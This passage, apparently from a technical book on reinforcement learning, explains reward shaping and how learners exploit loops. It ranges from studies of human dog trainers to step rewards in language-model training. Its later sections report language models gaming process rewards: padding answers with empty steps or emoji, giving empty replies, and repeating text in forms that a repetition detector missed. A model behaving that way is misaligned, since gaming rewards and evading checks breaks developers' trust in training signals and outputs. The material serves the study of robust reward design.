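Trainers may create these loops because they don't think of rewards as something to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this idea in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, using a virtual dog in a garden of nine tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and should follow a path up two tiles and right two tiles to reach the house. The other four tiles are flower beds.

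A trainer who wants to tell the dog which moves are right would reward each step along the path and each step out of the flower beds, and punish the others. Let every right step earn 1 point and every wrong step lose 1. One step before the house, the dog can go in for 1 point. It can also turn down into the flower beds, lose a point, and then earn 3 points on the way back to the same tile. With γ = 0.9, repeating this circuit for ever is worth

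(−1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 4.18.

When the discount factor γ is above about 0.74, a dog earns more discounted reward by repeating the circuit than by entering the house. A dog that treats the same points as feedback on whether its moves are right or wrong learns to enter the house.

In the first experiment, 39 people each gave feedback on all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. They used a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Ho and colleagues had chosen in advance a six-step circuit that went along the path, into the flower beds and back to the start. On average, the feedback for its six steps added up to +1.20. For a learner with γ = 0.99, 38 of the 39 trainers had created a circuit worth repeating.

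The trainers also judged which sequences of feedback a dog would like. Thirty-five of the 39 thought it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback. Ho and colleagues combined such judgements with each trainer's own feedback and concluded that 36 had "knowingly" created at least one loop with a net positive reward. This may overstate the trainers' foresight, since a person can know that a dog would enjoy a sequence without noticing that the dog could seek it out.

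Most trainers followed one of two patterns. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another sixteen rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so the dog could collect rewards by walking back and forth in front of the house. Eleven of these sixteen had mentioned going to the house when they described the task, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the pattern. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same data, found just one trainer whose feedback would have suited a learner that maximizes reward.

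The wording of the slider made little difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, half could give only physical feedback, from shocks to biscuits, and half could give only verbal feedback, scolding and praise. Loops that gave the learner a net positive reward appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

### Trainers who watch the loop happen

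A trainer who sees one dog improve could start with generous rewards and then withdraw them. In the next experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They didn't know that the dog was following a script. It improved, did the task perfectly for two days, and then walked the six-step circuit on the last day. The trainers' feedback for that circuit still averaged +0.67, and Ho and colleagues report that 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

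The trainers did reduce their rewards when they had seen more perfect days. Another 41 people watched the dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the circuit. This time the feedback averaged +0.19, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−0.17 to 0.55). However, the trainers still rewarded the correct steps on the path, and Ho and colleagues tested only this one circuit, so other circuits may still have given a net reward. A learner that responded to rewards from the start would also have found the loop long before the trainers withdrew those rewards.

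The last set of experiments used learners that did respond to feedback. There were three versions, each with 180 trainers divided among six learning programs. Four programs maximized reward: two learned by trial and error, as Q-learning does, and two had a map of the garden and planned ahead. Within each pair, one started with neutral estimates and the other with high ones. The other two programs treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted. Training lasted ten simulated days of at most ten steps each. Two versions showed a dog, and one showed a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

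People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the programs that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned the whole task. The reward-maximizers tended to collect rewards along the path without going in. Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the learner finished in fewer than seven steps. By that measure, the two kinds of program differed significantly in all three versions (p < 0.001).

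People had less success teaching programs that were better at maximizing reward. In all three versions, trainers had less success with planners than with trial-and-error learners. In both dog versions, they also had less success with programs that started with high estimates and so explored more thoroughly. A trial-and-error learner with neutral estimates sometimes got stuck in the habit of walking to the house before it had learned that pacing brought more reward. This learning trap led it to solve the task, whereas a more capable program would have escaped the trap and ended up in the loop.

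Trainers kept giving rewards despite the looping. In the first dog version, reward-maximizers got about the same feedback for correct steps on the way to the house as the other programs did (p = 0.86), and the planners got slightly more reward than the trial-and-error learners. These learners moved randomly 20% of the time, which might have hidden the loop. But trainers also kept giving rewards in the second version, where the dogs made no random moves.

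### Whether the trainer, the learner or the reading is at fault

A trainer could have prevented these loops. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, an artificial trainer gave a large reward only for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for stepping into the flower beds or walking backwards. All six programs learned the task from this feedback, including the two that treated it as evidence. So simple feedback can teach a reward-maximizer, but people didn't give it, even after watching the other kind fail. Ho and colleagues add that people who understand reinforcement learning commonly make the same mistake, so telling trainers how the learner works may not be enough.

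The learner is harder to blame, because a reward-maximizer that circles through the flower beds is solving the problem that the trainer's feedback defines. Its designer can lower the discount factor, γ, to compensate for the flawed feedback, but that limits how far ahead the learner can plan in any task.

The third possibility is that the fault lies in adding up feedback like a quantity. The programs that treated feedback as evidence started with a list of behaviours the trainer might want. One program's list contained all 2,592 ways of assigning a move to each tile outside the house. After each piece of feedback, the program used Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the behaviours that would make such feedback likely and lower the probability of the others. It then chose the move most likely to be correct.

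Suppose a learner has two possible moves on a tile and considers them equally likely to be right. It assumes that a trainer praises a right move 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. After one praise for going up, the probability that up is right is 90%. After two, it is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. Rewards that a learner adds up can grow without limit, but further praise can only bring this probability closer to 100%. A trainer can therefore praise the same step a thousand times without making it worthwhile for the learner to go back and repeat it.

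This method depends on correct assumptions about the trainer. The sixteen people who rewarded any step onto the path would have left such a learner unsure whether to go forward or back on some tiles. The two programs also learned at different speeds. In the first dog version, people had less success with the program that assumed each tile was good, bad or neutral in itself. At first it tended to treat the path tiles as the goal, and the trainers had to correct it. Of the trainers Ho and colleagues used to test the programs, only the simulated one treated rewards as incentives.

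The evidence about the trainers' intentions is also indirect. The experiments show that people's feedback suits a learner that reads it as a message, but the trainers may have failed to see how a loop arises or how to stop it. Other research makes the communicative account more plausible. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it sends the same message, and that people who are punished look for the intention behind the punishment.

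If human learners usually do this, parents and teachers can be careless with rewards and still succeed. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create loops that earn net reward at home and whether children learn to exploit them. The designer of the corridor seems to have made the same mistake as the dog trainers. One point for each step forward makes sense as a message that forward is the right direction, but Q-learning can't use it as one.

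## Ways of adding guidance without creating loops

The corridor's designer wants to tell the learner that forward is the right direction without rewarding it for going back and stepping forward again. The standard fix is to add a reward equal to the change in a potential Φ, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the potential is, so a bad guess at the potential only makes training longer. How much training time the added reward saves depends on how good the guess is.

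### The ideal potential

The best potential is the optimal value function, V∗, because the learner then only has to look one step ahead, as on the optimal map of the flight game. But a designer who already knew V∗ would not need the learner.

One way to avoid loops is to solve an easier version of the task first. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, describe a group that used the value function from a simulated pole-balancing task to train real hardware. Learning then worked with a discount factor of 0, but the group had to raise it when the value function was too inaccurate.

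Another way is to learn a rough value function alongside the precise one. The rough function groups similar states together, so it converges sooner and can serve as a potential for learning the precise one. Harutyunyan and colleagues credit this idea to Grześ and Kudenko (2008).

### Potentials that change during learning

A rough value function improves while the learner is using it, so the potential changes during training. The original proof assumed a fixed potential. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed that the pseudo-rewards still cancel if the program evaluates each state's potential at the moment the learner arrives there. For a learner that reaches s at time t and s′ at time t′, the pseudo-reward is

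γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

Suppose the near cell of the corridor has a potential of 5 when the learner arrives from the far cell, which has a potential of 0. The program then lowers the near cell's potential to 3 before the learner leaves. With γ = 0.99, arriving earns 4.95 points. To cancel that gain, leaving must subtract 5 points, the near cell's potential on arrival, because the penalty comes one step later and is discounted to 4.95. If the program used the new potential of 3 instead, the learner would keep 1.98 points after discounting, and it could gain them again if the potential rose and fell again.

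According to Forbes and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko proved that potentials that change over time do not alter the stable outcomes of games with several learners. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one is not equivalent to giving the learner different starting value estimates. The last state of an episode still needs a potential of 0.

### Turning any advice into a potential

Designers often know which actions are good without knowing how good each state is. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action:

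F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the learner's next action. Taken alone, this formula turns the advice around. If an expert gives one action a potential of 1 and everything else 0, then without discounting, taking that action earns 0 − 1 = −1. The learner therefore has to add Φ(s, a) to its estimates whenever it chooses. The recommended action starts with a lead of 1, and the reward of −1 removes this lead as the learner gains experience.

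Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted designers to be able to write down any bonus R†(s, a) and have the program find the potential. Their learner keeps a second set of estimates, Φ, which it trains on the negative of the bonus:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ].

The learning rate β is higher than the one for the main estimates. The pseudo-reward is again γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), with each value of Φ taken at the time of the visit. Once Φ has settled, the bracket averages 0, so the pseudo-reward averages R†. The designer seems to get both the intended bonus and the guarantee that comes with a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the learner would not have to add Φ back when choosing actions, provided that Φ started at 0.

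In their 20 × 20 grid, the converted bonus sped up learning, while adding the same bonus directly led the learner into a loop. They also tested the conversion on pole balancing, where the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table shows how many steps the pole stayed up at the end of training, out of a maximum of 10,000, averaged over 50 runs.

| Guidance | Best γ for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
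|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Converted advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Converted advice did best in both columns. But a loop does little harm in pole balancing, so these figures don't show whether the conversion prevents harmful loops.

The guarantee should have looked suspicious, because a pseudo-reward that ends up equal to the original bonus should also end up favouring the same loops. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identified the mistake. The learner's estimates at time t are off by the value of Φ at time t, not by its starting value, so starting Φ at 0 doesn't remove the need to add it back later.

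In the two-cell corridor, with γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1 point per forward step, a learner that paces back and forth values stepping back at 49.75 points and finishing at 11. By then Φ has settled at −49.75 for stepping back and −1 for finishing. Adding Φ to the learner's values gives 0 and 10, the correct task rewards, so the learner finishes. If it doesn't add Φ, it keeps pacing, as it would with the original bonus.

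Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a 2 × 2 grid with 1 point for reaching the goal and γ = 0.3. A "bad expert" gave 1 point for every move away from the goal. For a learner next to the goal, finishing is worth 1 point, while stepping away and back forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.3²) = 1.10, so the advice makes a loop optimal. Over 50 runs, learners that added the current Φ settled on the best policy, but learners with the converted advice did not, even when they started with 30% or 50% random moves.

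Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the success on the 20 × 20 grid. But the goal there was worth only 1 point, far less than a loop, so a fully trained learner should have ended up looping. Perhaps the conversion helped because training stopped early. While Φ is still being learned, the pseudo-reward is positive for moving from a familiar cell, where Φ is already negative, to a new one, where it is still 0, and this may have encouraged the learner to explore.

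The corrected learner was slower than one without advice in the small grid when a "good expert" rewarded moves towards the goal. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative. If Φ was −1 when the learner received its pseudo-reward and has since fallen to −3, adding back the current value takes away more than the advice added, so the learner avoids the moves that the expert recommended.

### Fading the advice out

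Behboudian and colleagues therefore left the reward alone and let the advice influence only the choice of action. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping, the learner estimates Q from the task reward and trains Φ on the negative of the advice as before. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Φ sums the negated advice, so subtracting it favours recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches 0. From then on the learner follows only its estimates of the task reward, so even bad advice cannot change which policy it should end up with. The learner found the best policy in the small grid with either expert, and good advice helped it learn faster in the 20 × 20 grid and in pole balancing.

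C is hard to choose. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values and kept the best. In the small grid, the best value was 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, so the bad advice disappeared ten times as fast. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good would not know which value to use. Fading also removes good advice, which can hurt if the learner still needs it.

### Curiosity bonuses and the noisy screen

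Designers who have no advice to give can reward the learner for exploring. However, a bonus for prediction errors can keep it watching a screen of flashing random images, as described earlier. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that a learner rewarded for accurate predictions instead may sit in front of a blank wall forever.

A bonus that shrinks with every visit prevents endless watching, but it can still reward stalling. Forbes and colleagues used a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a tile within an episode. If the goal is worth 1 point, waiting one step reduces the return by at most 1 − γ. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, that loss is at most 0.005 points, while the first three extra steps on a new tile add 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063. The best policy under the shaped reward therefore delays reaching the goal to collect these bonuses.

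These bonuses depend on the learner's history as well as its latest move, so the original theorem does not cover them. In potential-based intrinsic motivation, which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2024, the learner gets its curiosity bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on as usual. On the last of the episode's N steps, the program takes them all back with interest:

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

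The method subtracts each bonus by the end of the episode, increasing the deduction to offset discounting, so the bonuses and deductions in every episode have a discounted total of 0. Partway through an episode, the deductions for past bonuses are already fixed, and each new bonus adds a deduction of equal discounted value. The learner's next action therefore can't bring a net gain from bonuses. This holds for most curiosity bonuses, but not for those that depend on what the learner does later, such as some that reward it for keeping its options open.

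A bonus that is always deducted later can still help, because the learner takes a long time to find out about the deduction. Designers usually try to shorten the reward horizon, the number of steps a learner must look ahead, but Forbes and colleagues deliberately lengthen the horizon for learning that curiosity brings no net reward. However, a large deduction at the end of an episode can teach the learner that endings are bad, even at the goal. One remedy is to subtract the average bonus from each bonus. Another, part of a more general method called generalized reward matching, is to deduct each bonus after a fixed number of steps instead of at the end.

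Forbes and colleagues tested these variants on the larger DoorKey task, with episodes of up to 640 steps. These are the results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995; all three repayment methods in the table also subtract the average bonus:

| Method | Training steps until performance settled | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | did not settle | 634.8 |
| Curiosity bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
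| Repaid at the end | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

With repayment at the end but without subtracting the average, the learner did no better than with no bonus. Even with the subtraction, it took about 13 more steps per episode than the best methods, although by the theorem the optimal policy was the same. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the learner never gains by stalling, and all the methods reached the goal in 36 or 37 steps. Each figure comes from 16 processes that trained one learner in parallel, so the table gives little evidence of how much results would vary if the training were repeated.

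On another grid, a learner had to walk along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. Without a curiosity bonus, it found the best route after about 500 episodes. The bonus here was the error of a network trained to predict the output of a second, random network (random network distillation). With this bonus, the learner took about 4,000 episodes to reach a similar score and settled on a less direct route. Repayment with the average subtracted largely removed the distraction.

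### When episodes are long

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, then tried these repairs on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a learner rarely scores without encouragement to explore. Episodes could last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99, taking back a first-step bonus at the end of an episode that long requires a deduction more than 10¹⁹ times as large as the bonus. After such deductions the learner stood still and never scored, though there was only one run of each variant.

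Repaying after one step avoided these huge numbers, but the learner still scored significantly less than one with the plain curiosity bonus. Fading out the bonus worked well at first. Forbes and colleagues set it to reach 0 halfway through training, but the score dropped as the bonus approached 0 and never recovered. The learner apparently still needed the bonus to explore.

Their new method lets the learner keep its bonuses unless they would change which action is better. It estimates future task rewards and future bonuses separately. Suppose the current policy is worth 10 points in task reward and 1 in bonuses, while another action is worth 8 in task reward and 5 in bonuses. The action's total of 13 would exceed the current policy's 11, so the method cuts the action's bonus by slightly more than 2. If the action had only 2 points in bonuses, its total would be 10, and the method would leave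 the bonus unchanged.

In general, let Ω be the current policy's total minus the action's total. The method adds

- min(0, Ω − ε) if the action earns less task reward than the current policy,
- max(0, Ω) otherwise,

where ε is a tiny positive number. The second rule raises the bonus of an action that is at least as good for the task but would otherwise look worse.

A designer who knows the task reward can also use some bonuses that are not potential-based. For example, doubling every task reward leaves the best policy unchanged, even though the bonus, which equals the original reward, is generally not potential-based. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which assumes that the designer doesn't know the task reward.

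Like the ideal potential, the guarantee requires good estimates of the task's values, which the learner is still trying to find. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a version that introduces the corrections gradually as the estimates improve. It scored highest and was the only version they reported as significantly better than the plain curiosity bonus (p = 0.038). All versions did significantly better than fading out. These results come from a single game, so it is unclear how widely they apply.

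### Rewarding what the learner has found out

Lidayan and colleagues attach the potential to the learner's knowledge. They include its whole history h in the state and use

F = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁).

The value of such a state has two parts. One is what the learner could expect from its position with its initial beliefs, and the other is how much better it can do because of what it has learned. Watching the noisy screen produces large prediction errors but adds to neither part.

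They prove two theorems. The first concerns meta-learning, in which one program searches for a good way for another to learn. In this setting, a pseudo-reward is guaranteed to leave the best way of learning unchanged if and only if it has the form above. The second concerns ordinary learners and requires a potential that never falls during training and has an upper limit. Its remaining rises therefore eventually become too small to make a much worse policy look best.

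In one test by Lidayan and colleagues, a learner chose among 100 levers, one of which paid 10 points. The potential was the number of different levers it had tried. With γ = 0.9, the added reward was 0.9 points higher for trying a new lever than for repeating an old one. Once the learner had tried them all, the added reward was −10 for every pull, whichever lever it chose. The learner explored more than it did without a bonus and still settled on the paying lever. When the researchers instead rewarded variety in the last ten pulls, the learner kept switching between the paying lever and the others.

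This constant of −10 is harmless because the task never ends. In a task with episodes, it would act like a penalty on every step.

One meta-learning test used two levers that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and each game allowed ten pulls. Players received a bonus for pulling whichever lever had paid out first. Adding this bonus directly to the reward produced players that stuck with that lever even when it was the worse one. Using the bonus as a potential instead made the search faster and still led to the best strategy.

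In a Mountain Car experiment, the car first received a bonus for being far from the bottom of the valley. It climbed higher early in training but later avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Using the distance as an ordinary potential removed this problem but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost points whenever it rolled back to gain momentum. Using the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, as the potential worked better. Rolling back no longer lowered the potential, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner on average over ten runs.

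Lidayan and colleagues deal with the noisy screen by splitting curiosity into two potentials. The first is the prediction error of a fixed model, which depends only on where the learner is. If this error is 5 at the screen and 1 elsewhere, and γ = 0.99, walking up to the screen earns 3.95 points, each further step of watching loses 0.05, and leaving loses 4.01. The screen may attract the learner once, but staying there brings no further gain. The second potential is the best accuracy so far of a model that the learner keeps improving, measured on a fixed set of examples. Random images can't raise this accuracy indefinitely. The designer can occasionally replace the fixed model and the examples, but only between episodes.

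Lidayan and colleagues also object to taking bonuses back at the end of every episode. The learner's discoveries are still useful in the next episode, so a potential that measures knowledge should not return to 0.

### One-off bonuses

A simpler way to stop a learner from collecting a bonus repeatedly is to give each bonus only once. The program has to keep a record of which bonuses it has already given, and the learner needs this information too. If the learner sees only its position, it can't tell whether a bonus is still available and may go back for one that is gone.

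A bonus given only once in all of training can guide exploration, but it can't affect which policy is best afterwards because the learner can't collect it again. The count of levers works much like this. If the bonus is instead available once per episode, it can permanently change which route the learner prefers, as it did for the delivery robot that took a detour through the hall.

However, the learner can't lose more reward than the bonuses add up to. In DoorKey, the language model gives one-off bonuses of 0.2 points for the key and 0.25 for the door, so these alone could make the learner give up at most 0.45 of the 1 point for reaching the goal.

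Taking the bonus back at the end removes even this risk. The delivery robot's potential would be 0 before it enters the hall, 2 afterwards and 0 at the charging station. With γ = 0.99, the robot earns 1.98 points for entering the hall and loses 2 points for arriving at the station one step later, a loss that is discounted to 1.98. The detour no longer earns extra points, so the robot goes straight to the station.

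### Why engineers still use unsafe bonuses

Jeon and colleagues note that most successful reinforcement learning on robots adds bonuses directly, without a potential. Earlier studies had mostly compared the two approaches on grids and other small problems, but Jeon and colleagues used a simulated humanoid that controlled ten leg joints and had to run and turn at commanded speeds.

All versions had the same basic reward for following commands, moving smoothly and not straining the joints. One also got bonuses for keeping its body upright, staying at a certain height and using its legs symmetrically. Another used these three measures as potentials, so it was rewarded for improving on them but not for maintaining them. Jeon and colleagues trained each version ten times and scored it by the basic reward alone. The version with potentials learned only marginally faster.

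Even this version didn't follow the theorem exactly. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside the potential term made learning unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the learner still discounted its rewards with γ = 0.99. The difference from the safe form is easy to calculate:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The last term is a direct bonus of one hundredth of the potential. A perfectly upright robot gets 0.01 points per step from it, compared with 5 points from the direct posture bonus and up to 10 for running at the right speed. The term is technically unsafe, but the distortion is small. With the safe form, the same robot would get −0.01 points per step for staying upright. That is correct in the long run but confusing for a learner that is still improving.

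Direct bonuses are also less dangerous for a running robot than for one that has to reach a goal. A running robot can collect a posture bonus forever while following its commands, much as a learner balancing a pole can collect a bonus while keeping the pole up. The bonus becomes harmful if it is so large that the robot holds a perfect pose instead of running as commanded.

Engineers may also want the bonus to change the best policy. If a robot can follow its commands equally well running upright or stooped, a direct bonus for posture can make running upright the better policy. A potential-based bonus can't do this, because it leaves both equally good. A posture bonus used this way is part of the task reward, and calling it guidance hides a decision about what the robot should do.

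Jeon and colleagues found that the main advantage of potentials over direct bonuses was that they worked with a much wider range of weights. Direct bonuses needed careful tuning to keep them from competing with the commands. Engineers often spend a lot of time on this tuning, so potentials can save work even when they barely speed up training.

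## Step rewards in the training of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it by reinforcement learning, developers give it a prompt, let it write an answer and reward the result. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or hits the length limit. For a maths problem, the task reward is typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Nearly all training programs set γ = 1.

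A single score for forty steps of reasoning doesn't show which steps were wrong. Developers therefore sometimes add a process reward model, a second network that scores each step. They train it on examples of good and bad steps. People labeled the steps by hand for one large dataset, PRM800K. A cheaper method has a model continue several times from each step and counts the step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Developers who add these step scores to the reward for the final answer are using pseudo-rewards, and they rarely check whether the scores could mislead the model.

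### Why no state comes back

A language model can only add to its text, so the possible answers form a tree that starts at the prompt and branches at every token. The model can never return to an earlier state, which makes a loop in the strict sense impossible.

On such a tree, every pseudo-reward is a difference of potentials. Give the prompt a potential of 0 and work outwards. If going from text s to the longer text s′ earns F, set

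Φ(s′) = [F(s, s′) + Φ(s)]/γ.

Each text has exactly one predecessor, so only one route leads to it and its potential is uniquely defined. With γ = 1, that potential is the sum of the step rewards given so far. The same construction works for an agent that calls tools, as long as the results of the calls become part of the text.

Even absurd step rewards have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but they can violate the condition on terminal states. With γ = 1, all finished answers to a prompt must have the same potential, which means that their step rewards must add up to the same total. If they do, the step rewards are safe for any task reward. Otherwise, answers with higher totals have an advantage. A small advantage may do no harm, because a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one if their totals differ by less than the reward for being right. But it can still decide which of two right answers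 the model prefers.

### Repetition in place of the loop

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24. A right answer takes three steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and the sum, 408. The process reward model gives each step 0.9, and the right result receives 1 point. A second answer consists of "17 × 20 = 340" repeated ten times. A third has the same ten lines followed by a correct solution.

| Answer | Right? | Sum of step scores | Shaped reward |
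|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | yes | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| One step ten times, no result | no | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| One step ten times, then the solution | yes | 10.8 | 11.8 |

The ten copies are ten different states, because the text before each one is longer, but they earn reward like ten rounds of a loop. With γ = 1, the model loses nothing by finishing later, unlike the learner in the corridor, so any score above 0 is enough to make another step worthwhile until the model reaches the length limit.

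The best policy under this reward adds unnecessary steps and then gives the correct answer, so in principle the bonus need not reduce accuracy. In practice, a model that has started padding can raise its reward faster by adding steps than by learning arithmetic, and it may hit the length limit before it gives an answer.

### Models that learned to pad

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed step rewards misleading a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. A right answer was worth 5 points and each step up to 1 point, so six well-scored steps could earn more than a right answer. During training, the answers grew longer and the number of steps rose sharply. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model began with phrases such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), which name a task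 without doing it. Later steps were single words or emoji. The answer received 146.42 points in total, which takes more than 140 steps.

Some of the late steps scored only 0.12 or 0.13. The process reward model had apparently detected that they were poor, but it still rewarded them because its lowest score is 0. A more accurate model would not have removed the incentive to produce such steps if it still scored nonsense above 0.

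The way Gao and colleagues labelled the steps may also explain why repetition scored well. They called a step correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. Repeating a true line leaves the problem just as solvable, so the copy counts as a correct step. The score measures how good the model's position is, so adding it up at every step rewards the model for staying in a good position, like the humanoid robot's direct bonus for good posture. Potential-based shaping would reward only improvements in position.

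Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Clipping replaces each score r by min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. Good steps then earn 0 and bad ones lose points, so no number of extra steps can raise the total. Differencing, which they call Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets only the reward for correctness. In a four-step answer the total is

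(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ = r₁.

The step rewards add up to the score of the first step, however long the answer is. This total still depends on the answer, so the test fails, but by at most 1 point, compared with the 5 points given for a correct answer.

The table gives the accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always chose its most likely token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
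|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% |
| Correctness only | 30.6% |
| Correctness and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correctness and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Correctness and differenced scores | 30.7% |
| Correctness and scores clipped, then differenced | 31.4% |

Training on raw step scores more than halved the original model's accuracy in the first of five passes through the data, and performance fell further in later passes. The repairs prevented this damage, but even the best of them beat the plain correctness reward by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance.

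Differencing bounds the total reward, but on its own it can still encourage a model to delay finishing. Training methods usually credit a step with only the rewards that come after the decision to write it. Suppose the model can finish now or write one more step with a score of 0.9 and then finish. From that point, the extra step adds 0.9, while finishing immediately adds nothing. The extra step also lowers the previous step's reward by 0.9, but the update for the new step doesn't include that earlier reward. Clipping the scores before differencing removes the incentive to delay, because a good step then scores 0.

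A more obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for every step. In Gao and colleagues' tests on artificial answers, some repetitive answers still scored higher than the correct solution under such a penalty. To deter padding steps that score 0.9, the penalty would have to exceed 0.9, and then honest steps would lose points too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, still lists clipping and differencing among the remedies for repetition.

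Length penalties can also reduce accuracy. In *Length Value Model* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model that another group had trained with a length penalty. On problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, it wrote 5,599 tokens on average and solved 51% of the problems, while the original model wrote 6,595 and solved 60%. Other parts of that training may have contributed to the drop.

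### Counting only the worst step

DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that developed the reasoning model R1, listed process reward models, which score each step of an answer, among its unsuccessful attempts. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to adding up the step scores. They propose valuing an answer by its lowest step score, which repeating steps cannot raise.

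To do this without rewriting the training program, they multiply each score rᵢ by a weight,

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and add up the results. With a small T, almost all the weight falls on the worst step. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 and T = 0.1, the value they used in training, the weighted total is 0.201. Steps after the worst one then get almost no credit or blame.

One answer generated during training shows the difference between using the sum of the step scores and using their minimum. It began with three thinking steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. Six solution steps followed, several of them wrong, and all nine scores added up to 2.54. Training with the sum made the thinking steps more likely, even though the answer was wrong, and made the solution steps less likely. A model that keeps learning this way ends up thinking without ever solving anything. Training with the minimum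 made every step less likely, especially the first wrong one.

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the sum of step rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum instead, the model trained stably for more than 200 steps. On one benchmark, it reached the same accuracy as with a reward for correctness alone, in about 30% of the steps.

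| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Correctness only | 48.3% |
| Minimum of step scores only | 48.3% |
| Minimum, plus correctness on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% in the third row, but the five scores in that row average 48.3%. The combined method's lead also comes largely from one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The method scored 82.5% on it and both rivals scored 60%, which accounts for 4.5 points of the 5-point lead in average score. These scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect anything that went wrong later in training.

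Without any correctness reward, the model was again exploiting the step scores by training step 270. Its answers were "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Using the minimum step score rewards an answer for containing no bad step, and the surest way to avoid a bad step is to attempt nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it cannot detect that no solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. In the comparison above, providing true answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable.

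Even then, the minimum doesn't discourage repetition, because it gives the three-step product the same reward with or without nine extra copies of the first step. In a run with doubled step scores, the first long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct appeared at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. When the researchers withheld the reward from answers that a repetition detector caught, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed. No state had recurred in the formal sense, but a network that treats similar texts alike can learn to repeat itself regularly within a few updates.

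### Bonuses for using a tool

Developers also reward actions other than reasoning steps, such as searching the web before answering. If each search earns 0.1 points and a right answer earns 1, eleven pointless searches earn more than a right answer. Rewarding only the first search limits the distortion to 0.1 points, but the model still gains by making one pointless search before every answer.

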